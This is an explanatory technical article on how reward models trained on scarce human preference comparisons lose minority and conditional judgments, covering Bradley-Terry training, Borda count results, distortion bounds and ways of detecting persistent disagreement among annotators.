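# What simple reward models fail to capture when human preference data is scarce

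## How a reward model turns human choices into one score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and training adjusts the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Developers of AI assistants rely on reward models because nobody can write a formula for a kind tone or a clear explanation, and people cannot judge every answer a system produces while it trains.

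The score has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the best-scoring ones as new training examples. In both cases, the score stands in for a human judge. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things that end up in this one number, along with the annotator's culture and even the annotation interface.

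Compressing human choices into one score is most likely to lose minority and conditional judgments. Minority judgments are stable preferences that most annotators do not share. Conditional judgments, such as wanting a brief answer when in a hurry, hold only in some situations.

### Collecting the comparisons

People almost always see one prompt and two answers and report which answer they prefer, but the response options vary. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Because the scale has an even number of points, annotators cannot report a tie and must favor one answer, which is called a forced choice. Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, lets them report a tie or reject both answers. In the 128,317 Arena votes that Fradkin,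 Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 17% were ties and 15% were "both bad".

Little of this detail reaches the reward model, because developers usually reduce each judgment to a chosen answer and a rejected one. When Meta trained Llama 2, it also used the strength of each preference, requiring a wider score gap when annotators strongly preferred one answer. It dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

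Preference datasets often leave out disagreement between annotators too. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected three to five judgments of each pair of responses and kept the three that agreed most. If even those three were far apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes minority judgments before any model is trained on the data.

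### The Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models are language models with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number once the model has processed the whole answer. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

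The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1.39 means A wins 80% of the time, and a gap of 2.20 means 90%. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives it, taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping the sign gives the loss for one comparison:

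loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the chosen answer leads by 1.39, the loss is 0.22. If it trails by 1.39, the loss is 1.61.

Suppose the data contains many comparisons that the model can't distinguish, and answer A wins a share p of them. If A's score exceeds B's by g, the average loss is −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(g)). Its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. This gives g = log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the win rate. The fitted gap therefore depends only on the win rate and not on the mixture of people and situations that produced it, which causes much of the trouble with reward models.

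The formula assumes that one score per answer can account for everybody's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways that real preferences break this assumption, including cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and annotators who want different things. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation".

### Why human comparisons are scarce

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human comparison costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. A comparison that AI models both write and label costs one or two cents. At $1.30 each, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons. Specialists cost more. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with delivery over about six weeks and some of the early batches wasted. The data also becomes less useful over time, because comparisons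 work best when they cover answers from the current family of models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

Developers supplement scarce human labels with machine labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs, most of them without human checking. This may work well for average quality. Banerjee and colleagues found that on helpfulness, AI-labeled data did at least as well as human data at every budget where they tried both. But they used an AI judge to measure quality, and each of their labels was the majority verdict from 32 votes by a single model. Such labels don't show which people would have disagreed.

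For minority and conditional judgments, the number of comparisons per person or per situation matters most, and it is small even in large datasets. The table covers Anthropic's 2022 dataset (HH), HelpSteer3, the French government's comparison site compar:IA, and two datasets that record who made each choice, PRISM and Community Alignment. Most of the figures come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment.

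| Dataset | Size | Annotators | Comparisons per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 comparisons | 115 | unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | 1,500 | 19 (median) |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | 67 (median) |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs, 3–5 judgments each | over 6,400 | roughly 20–30 (mean) |
| compar:IA | over 250,000 votes | no user accounts | unknown |

compar:IA deliberately has no user accounts, to keep the barrier to taking part low (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). As a result, nobody can link two votes to one person over time.

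A single comparison is also an unreliable record of what someone prefers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. That is about the rate expected if each choice independently had an 80% chance of matching a fixed underlying preference. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that someone with 19 recorded comparisons may have only about 15 that match their underlying preference.

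### A worked example: urgent prompts

Suppose an assistant can answer any question in detail or briefly. On ordinary prompts, 80% of people prefer the detailed answer and 20% the brief one, and each person's taste is fixed. Users mark the other 5% of prompts as urgent, and on those everyone prefers the brief answer. People always choose the answer they prefer.

A pooled reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons without any record of who made them. If its input also lacks the urgency mark, it fits one score gap to all prompts. The detailed answer wins 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the comparisons in its data, so the fitted gap is log(0.76 / 0.24) = 1.15, whereas ordinary prompts alone would have given log(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. The model therefore slightly understates how popular detail is on ordinary prompts and wrongly ranks the detailed answer first on every urgent prompt.

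Adding inputs changes the share of choices a model can predict:

| What the model receives | Ordinary prompts | Urgent prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| the answers only | 80% | 0% | 76% |
| answers and urgency | 80% | 100% | 81% |
| answers and the person's taste | 100% | 20% | 96% |
| answers, urgency and taste | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training amplifies the gap of 1.15. In the usual form of RLHF, a penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to its starting point. According to Raheja and Pochhi, optimal training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. With β at 0.1, a gap of 1.15 multiplies the odds in favor of detail by about 100,000. An assistant that started out equally likely to give a detailed or a brief answer would almost never give a brief one, though people want one 24% of the time.

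Real data shows a roughly similar pattern. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the tastes of Arena users and asked how often a system that picks among ten models' answers would beat one that always serves the single best model. The predicted win rate was 54% when the system picked by the prompt alone and 65% when it also used the user's tastes. These figures come from simulations with a fitted choice model that treats each user's tastes as known, so they show the potential gain. A live system would first have to learn those tastes.

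### Four causes of loss

A reward model can rank detail first on urgent prompts for four different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

The choice depended on information the model never receives, which researchers call hidden context. Perhaps the data pipeline dropped the urgency mark, or nobody recorded who was choosing. More comparisons of the same kind only make the 76% estimate more precise.

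A reward model can receive the urgency mark and still be unable to express how the preference for detail changes on urgent prompts. Suppose the score is a plain sum, r = a × detailed + b × urgent. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so b enters both scores and cancels, and the gap between the detailed answer and the other is a on every prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that under Bradley-Terry, a term that depends on the prompt alone does not change the predicted preferences. A term that depends on the person alone cancels in the same way. To capture the change, the score needs an interaction, c × detailed × urgent, which makes the gap a + c on urgent prompts. A large language model can easily represent this interaction, but in a linear score over a short list of features, someone has to add it by hand.

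*Underfitting* can occur even when the model has the input and the right form, and the data contain the exception. Training still leaves c too close to zero. Weight penalties have this effect, and stopping early can too; Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. If training ends with a at 1.3 and c at −1.0, the gap on urgent prompts is +0.3, which gives the detailed answer a 57% chance of being preferred. The model therefore gets every urgent prompt wrong, even though it has learned most of the exception.

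Having few data can cause estimation error, where the model fits its sample well but the sample represents the population poorly. A person who makes 19 comparisons sees about one urgent prompt on average, and has a 38% chance of seeing none. With 67 comparisons, the chance of seeing none falls to 3%. If real choices match a fixed preference only 80% of the time, a single urgent comparison misleads one time in five.

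Learning theory makes much the same distinctions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats what a network can express, what its training procedure selects and what carries over beyond the sample as separate questions. Missing inputs come before all of these, since they concern what the data contains. The remedies also conflict. A more flexible model is less likely to have the wrong form or to underfit, but it needs more comparisons to keep estimation error down. The error bound in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) accounts for this with a term for the complexity of the model class at the given sample size. A developer with little human data therefore has a good reason to choose a simple model, but that model is likely to miss exceptions.

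### Why average accuracy hides the causes

Developers usually judge a reward model by held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons not used in training for which it scores the preferred answer higher. In the example, all four causes can produce the same accuracy, 76%, with the same failure on every urgent prompt. The model would also learn a gap of 1.15 and reach 76% if everyone always preferred detail but clicked the wrong button 24% of the time, and in that case it would have missed nothing about their preferences. Accuracy is also insensitive to rare conditions, since a complete failure on 5% of prompts can lower it by at most five percentage points. A model given each person's taste but no urgency mark reaches 96% while failing on four in five urgent prompts.

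Test sets can make this worse. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per pair, and scored models against the majority verdict, which is a reasonable way to reduce noise. But in the urgent-prompt example, with enough annotators per pair, the majority verdict is "detailed" on every ordinary prompt, so a model that used the urgency mark but ignored the 20% minority would score 100%.

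Comparing accuracy with human agreement is also an unreliable way to judge how much a reward model has left to learn. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model scored 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences, and Banerjee and colleagues cite 63% as the rate at which annotators of Anthropic's helpfulness data agreed with one another. Such figures can make a model seem to have little left to learn even when it could improve substantially. In the example, two randomly chosen people agree on about 70% of prompts and the model reaches 76% accuracy, but the 24% it gets wrong are all stable preferences that a better-informed model could predict.

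## What one pooled score settles on, even with unlimited comparisons

Unlimited comparisons would remove estimation error, but people would still disagree, and a pooled reward model would still rank the answers in a single order. Under idealized conditions, that order matches the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### The Borda count theorem

The Borda count of an answer is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda counts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each answer any score. It allows any kind of hidden context, including differences between people or in labeling instructions, and random mistakes.

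Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that also covers answers drawn unevenly, as long as the two answers in a pair are independent draws. At the lowest point of the loss, moving any single score up or down no longer helps. Setting that slope to zero for an answer y gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y preferred to z),

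where both averages run over the alternatives z. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Training therefore matches each answer's average win rate, even when it can't match the win rate in every pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' version also allows a penalty on the squared scores. The penalty shrinks the gaps between scores, but it can't reorder answers by itself when every answer has its own free score and every pair is equally common.

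The same paper shows that an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in each person's ranking. Someone who strongly prefers their top answer therefore adds exactly as much to its score as someone who barely prefers it.

### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

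Suppose 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, because it wastes a little of their time, and the other 20%, who are poorer, gain 20 units. The average effect is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = +3.2. If all students choose the answer that is better for them, the answer with the grant wins only 20% of comparisons, and its score is 1.39 below the other answer's. The gap would be the same if the poorer students gained 2,000 units.

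Randomness in people's choices helps a little, because people with weak preferences make more mistakes. If each student instead follows a Bradley-Terry formula with these utilities, the richer students pick the grant answer 27% of the time and the poorer students almost always pick it. The grant answer then wins 41.5% of comparisons, which narrows the gap to −0.34 but leaves it with the wrong sign.

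Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, showed that when choices are random in this way, pooled training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. The result assumes that utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution. A choice has variance 0.25 if the person is equally likely to pick either answer, and about 0.05 if they would pick the same answer 95% of the time.

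In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's weight falls in inverse proportion as their preferences get stronger, so their pull on the result, which is weight times preference, levels off at a constant. Going from a typical utility gap of 1 to one of 10 roughly doubles that pull, and much stronger preferences add almost nothing more. The formula therefore implies that the most decided people keep some influence, although Aouad and colleagues conclude that they drop out entirely in the limit.

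### How the other answers change the ranking

With two answers, the Borda count is simply a majority vote. With three or more, it can disagree with the majority as well as with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example in which the utilities are as follows (the names are added here for readability):

| Answer | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Average utility | Borda count |
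|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| safe | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| plain | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The bold answer has the highest average utility and beats each of the others 60% to 40%. Training still ranks the safe answer first, because the safe answer beats the plain one 90% of the time. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favoring broad acceptability over deep support. That can be good in a compromise, but it can also favor bland answers that nobody loves.

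The result also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. If the plain answer made up less than a quarter of the sampled answers, with the other two equally common, the bold answer would come first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so an answer's share of the data may reflect the sampling process more than what people want. The bold answer would also come first if developers replaced the individual votes on each pair with the majority verdict before training. The model would then rank answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, known as the Copeland rule, and the bold answer wins both of its contests.

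In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how common this sensitivity is, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents liked each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed for 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. The test used survey options rather than chatbot answers, but it drew on real disagreements between people.

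### When comparisons reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training recovers the order of average utilities when people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers, except for some unusual distributions. Ordinary random error meets these conditions, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because people disagree far more about one answer than the other.

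Aouad and colleagues instead assume that disagreement is symmetric around the average. The majority's choice in each pair then has the higher average utility, although standard training can still get the order wrong. They therefore replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model agrees with each choice. In simulations with "digital twins", language models set up to imitate real survey respondents, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the error they can guarantee shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The symmetry assumption also fails in the Pell Grant example, where a few people gain a lot and many lose a little.

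In general, no method can recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two small populations:

- In one, half the people gain 3 units from answer B compared with answer A, and the other half lose 1. B is better by 1 unit on average.
- In the other, half gain 1 unit and half lose 3. B is worse by 1 unit on average.

Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so their data are identical, and no method can be right about both. This example assumes that people always choose what is better for them. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of random choice, including Bradley-Terry.

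### What the single score itself costs

The problems so far come mostly from missing information. The Bradley-Terry form adds a separate problem, because one score per answer can't reproduce some patterns of disagreement. Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and two groups of people. In group 1, 70% of people, A scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above C. In group 2, the other 30%, C scores 3 above B and B scores 3 above A. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own group's scores.

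A then beats B in 0.70 × 95.3% + 0.30 × 4.7% = 68% of comparisons, and B beats C equally often. A 68% win rate corresponds to a score gap of 0.76, so the gap between A and C would have to be 1.52, and A would beat C 82% of the time. The true figure is 70%, because A's win rate can't exceed group 1's 70% share of the votes, however large the gap. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores predict 63% for the neighboring pairs and 75% for A against C. More data or a larger network would not correct these errors.

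Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, give a general lower bound on the loss of a single Bradley-Terry model. They assume K groups, each making up at least a share ρ of the people behind the comparisons on every prompt. Their bound is

loss ≥ 2ρK × E[Var(p₁, …, p_K)] + H.

p_k is the probability that group k prefers the first answer, averaged over the answer pairs for a prompt. The variance is across groups, and E is the average over prompts. H is the uncertainty that remains in people's choices when their group is known.

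The proof first splits the loss into H and the divergence between each group's true probabilities and the model's predictions. It then averages over answer pairs, which can only lower the divergence, and applies the standard inequality that the divergence between two probabilities is at least twice their squared difference. Finally, it replaces each group's share with ρ and uses the fact that the average squared distance from any common prediction is at least the variance.

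The proof's only assumption about the model is that it makes the same prediction for every group. The same bound would therefore apply to a model that took both answers together as input and output a probability without scoring either one. The first term comes entirely from not knowing the group, and H comes from chance in people's own choices. Neither comes from using a single score, although Shen and colleagues present the result as a limitation of a single reward function.

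In the three-answer example, 21% of the best single-score model's average loss comes from chance in people's own choices, 78% from missing information about which group is choosing, and only about 1% from having one score per answer. Other patterns of disagreement would give other shares, but here, adding the group as an input would help far more than replacing the score with a more flexible formula.

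The bound is also weaker than it looks because it averages each group's preferences over answer pairs before comparing the groups. In Shen and colleagues' setup, both answers are independent draws from the same language model, so every group prefers the first one half the time on average. The variance across groups is then zero, however much they disagree about particular answers. Applied to A and B alone, the same argument gives a useful bound of 0.25, though the true loss from not knowing the group on that pair is 0.44.

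Restricting the scores can cause worse errors. If the score has to be a weighted sum of a few features, as in a very small reward model, the Borda theorem no longer applies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a constructed example in which everyone prefers one answer to another but the fitted model ranks them in the opposite order. The two answers differ only slightly in their features, so their order barely affects the loss, and the other comparisons determine weights that favor the wrong answer. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that this can't happen with unrestricted scores, because the Borda count always respects unanimous preferences.

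### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as a ratio called distortion. This is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility a given training method delivers, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method loses nothing.

They put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(s × (u(A) − u(B))). A larger s means that choices follow utility more reliably. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

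(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

When RLHF puts no limit on how far the language model may move from its starting point, the distortion is provably at most the square of this number.

| s | A person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Floor for any method | Ceiling for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% of the time | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

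The guarantees get worse as people choose more consistently, because mistakes help show how much people care. People who never make mistakes reveal only the order of their preferences.

The floor comes from a minority with a strong preference. Take s = 5 and suppose that 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the others. The other 80% get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every answer then wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons, even though the special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. A method that uses only anonymous win rates can't find the special answer except by luck, so it can lose a factor of 2.5 in average utility.

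Part of RLHF's loss is avoidable. *Nash learning from human feedback* uses win rates directly instead of scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals the floor, even when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. Under that restriction, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s. In their example, the training data mostly compare two answers with a third, popular one, and the scores rank those two in the wrong order. The language model almost never produces the popular answer and can't move far enough from its starting point to begin doing so, which leaves it choosing between the two misranked answers.

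A single score can lose very little predictive accuracy and still lead to much worse results when a language model is trained to maximize it. This is a worst case that requires training comparisons very different from the model's usual answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF fails this badly when the comparisons match those answers.

### What information about people can buy

Anonymity causes much of the trouble, so one remedy is to record something about who is choosing. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of choices by the same person are enough for an approximate correction, because they make it possible to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, which no standard estimator can do from anonymous data.

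At the other extreme, suppose one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues find a method that then recovers the total utility difference between two answers exactly, using only the unanimous verdicts. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that everyone picks answer y is the product of σ(gap) over the types, where the gap is a type's utility for y minus its utility for the alternative. The probability that everyone picks the alternative is the product of σ(−gap). The ratio of the first probability to the second is e raised to the sum of the gaps, so the log-odds of y among unanimous verdicts equal the total utility difference.

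Their example of summary lengths shows both the appeal and the cost. Three equally common types rate short, medium and long summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but pooled training ranks it first because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of individual comparisons. When all three types agree on which of short and medium is better, they choose short 73% of the time, which correctly ranks short above medium. But they agree on only 9% of trials, and the method discards the rest.

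Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of annotator, this waste is unavoidable for any method that trains the language model directly on preferences, without a reward model, and recovers the best policy exactly. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reward model on simulated users with three different tastes in length. Training on unanimous labels raised its agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, they drew new simulated labels until the three users agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded labels, which would be expensive to collect from real people. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids the waste, but requires knowing each annotator's type.

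A developer who knows which groups users belong to can also serve different answers to different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed an algorithm that, given enough data, reaches Gölz and colleagues' optimal factor for every group on a fixed list at once. The groups can overlap, and each person makes only one comparison. If a group's members share a favorite answer and the language model can change enough to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The algorithm requires people's group memberships both in training and when the model is used.

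They tested it on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The distortion for the worst-off of six groups averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled population and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random, with no learning. Pooled learning raised the population's average utility but left some groups worse off than no learning would have.

The theoretical guarantee requires far more data than this experiment had. At the coffee study's settings and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 190,000 sampled members of a group to limit the error in the group's win-minus-loss margin to 0.1. Brodkey and colleagues' experiment suggests that the method works with much less data, but the proof guarantees little for small groups.

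### Is average utility the right target?

Most of these results treat average utility as the goal, and people can reasonably reject that goal. The +3.2 in the Pell Grant example depends on a unit of utility meaning the same thing for a rich student and a poor one. If we instead rescale each person's utilities so that their better and worse answers are 1 unit apart, mentioning the grant gains 0.2 and loses 0.8, so the majority's answer has the higher average utility. Comparisons alone can't determine which scale to use.

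Average utility also lets a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. If 1% of users gain 500 units from answers that insult a rival group and the other 99% lose 1 unit each, average utility rises by about 4 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The Borda count limits each person's influence, so it protects against fanatics but also neglects the students who need the grant. Intensity is also hard to verify. Annotators can already gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and a system that responded to how strongly people claim to feel would give them a reason to exaggerate.

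Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society follows any preference that everyone shares, then society must maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't require the weights to be equal. Shirali and colleagues offer the more practical argument that adding a constant to all of one person's utilities leaves the comparisons and the order of the sums unchanged, but can change who counts as worst off. A rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off person therefore can't be applied using comparisons alone. Even so, they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and note that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

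This disagreement doesn't affect the urgent-prompt example. If the model could identify urgent prompts, average utility, majority vote and the Borda count would all rank the brief answer first.

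## Which differences between people forced choices cannot reveal

A developer has to know whether a minority exists before deciding how much weight to give it. If 20% of recorded choices favor the brief answer, a fifth of people may always want brevity, or everyone may want it a fifth of the time. Anonymous forced choices look the same in both cases, so collecting more of them does not help tell which is true.

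### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose many people compare the same two answers, each has to pick one, and they split 50–50. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that three very different populations could produce this result:

- Everyone is unsure. Each person leans one way when asked, but might lean the other way a moment later.
- Two equally large camps are firmly opposed.
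- Nobody has a preference, and everyone picks at random because the interface requires a choice.

If people are merely unsure, averaging their choices makes sense. If they fall into opposed camps, they may need different answers. If nobody has a preference, the developer may need to ask a clearer question. But a rule that uses only anonymous forced choices can't reliably tell any two of these populations apart. For at least one of the two, it will pick the wrong approach at least half the time, however large the sample.

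To make this precise, score a preference for the first answer as +1, a preference for the second as −1, and no preference as 0. If one person could answer the same question many times, their scores would have an average, m. Saravanan and colleagues define three quantities for each pair of answers:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of m over all people.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m over all people. It is zero if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic they are.
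- The share of non-choices, α, is the proportion of responses in which people have no preference.

The model assumes that people without a preference flip a fair coin when they have to choose. The coin favors neither answer on average, so the first answer wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of forced choices. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. For a given μ, they can take any non-negative values that satisfy

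α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

An even split (μ = 0) allows the widest range of τ and α. It can arise because everyone is unsure (τ = 0, α = 0), because people fall into opposed camps (τ = 1, α = 0), or because no one has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). Near-unanimous choices allow a much narrower range. If the first answer wins 95% of the time, τ can't exceed 0.19 and α can't exceed 0.10.

### What repeats and abstentions add

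Asking the same people twice identifies τ. The product of two scores is +1 if the choices agree and −1 if they differ, so the probability of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. Two randomly chosen people answer independently, which makes their average product μ². One person's two answers are also independent once m is fixed, so their average product is m². Averaged over everyone, m² equals μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. Therefore:

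- two people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2;
- one person disagrees with themselves with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2;
- the difference is τ/2.

Doubling the gap between the two disagreement rates gives the persistent part. The ordinary prompts in the earlier example, where detail won 80% of comparisons, show how much this can matter:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | τ | α |
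|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone prefers detail 80% of the time | 32% | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% always prefer detail, 20% always prefer brevity | 32% | 0% | 0.64 | 0 |
| 60% always prefer detail, 40% have no preference | 32% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.40 |

In the last population, nobody prefers the brief answer. Every vote for it comes from a coin flip, yet the anonymous data match those from a population where 20% of people consistently prefer it.

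Asking people the same question again can't identify α, the share with no preference, because at an even split these people and unsure people both contradict themselves half the time. Letting people abstain identifies α directly as the share who do. But abstentions alone can't distinguish unsure people from opposed camps, since neither group abstains and both split evenly. Identifying all three quantities requires both repeated questions and the option to abstain.

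Saravanan and colleagues checked this on synthetic data. They simulated pairs of answers that called for averaging, personalizing or asking again, and gave all three kinds the same anonymous win rates. A rule that used only forced choices did about as well as guessing. Rules that added either repeats or abstentions still confused two of the three kinds, and only a rule that added both reliably picked the right response. The simulated people followed the same model as the proofs, so the test doesn't measure how much real annotators persistently disagree.

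Real annotators may violate these assumptions. Those who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes disagreement look more persistent than it is. People may press a tie button to save effort, or click "both bad" while still preferring one of the answers. If they tend to pick the first or longer answer when they have no preference, their choices aren't a fair coin flip, and even μ no longer measures preference alone. A high τ also doesn't prove that people have different values, since some annotators may consistently interpret the instructions differently from others.

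Asking the same question twice is a particularly poor way to detect conditional judgments. Someone might want brief answers only when in a hurry. If a researcher asks on a busy day and again on a quiet one, the two choices conflict and look like noise. If both questions come during the same busy hour, the person seems to prefer brief answers all the time. Distinguishing a conditional preference from noise or a fixed preference requires recording the situation as well as who answered.

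Estimating τ for a single pair of answers also takes many people. Even if μ is known exactly, asking 100 people twice can leave a standard error of about 0.1. If μ is instead estimated from a few anonymous choices, the estimate of τ is also biased, because squaring a noisy estimate of μ makes μ² too large on average. For an evenly split pair with four anonymous choices, this makes the simple estimate of τ too low by 0.25 on average, though Saravanan and colleagues provide a correction. The average τ across a dataset is easier to estimate, because the identity also holds for averages over many pairs, but a developer could not tell from that average which pairs divide people.

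### Why a third answer helps

Populations also differ in which preferences are correlated. Someone who likes one detailed answer will probably like another, and a model that captured this correlation could predict many of a person's preferences from a few choices. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that pairwise win rates can't reveal these correlations but best-of-three choices can. They use a probit model, which assumes that people's utilities for the answers follow a joint normal distribution.

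Take two detailed answers, A and B, and a brief one, C. All three have the same average utility, and people's utilities for each vary equally. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. The results differ when people choose the best of three:

| | A and B unrelated | A and B correlated at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 50% | 50% |
| C chosen as best of three | 33% | 45% |
| A chosen as best of three | 33% | 27.5% |
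| people who prefer A to C also prefer B to C | 67% | 90% |

C's utility is unrelated to the others in both columns. When A's and B's utilities are correlated, A and B split the votes of people who like detail, and C gains. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to three options predicts a third of the votes for each answer in both cases, because it assumes that adding an answer never changes the ratio between the other answers' shares.

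A best-of-three choice helps because someone who picks A shows that they prefer it to both B and C. Separate comparisons by different people don't show whether the same person holds both preferences. Pairwise choices could provide similar information if the dataset recorded which ones came from the same person.

The general proof also covers answers with unequal averages. For any such population and any set of three or more answers, infinitely many other combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise win rates. If people instead pick the best of three answers, only one combination fits their choices, apart from the choice of scale and a zero point for each person's utilities.

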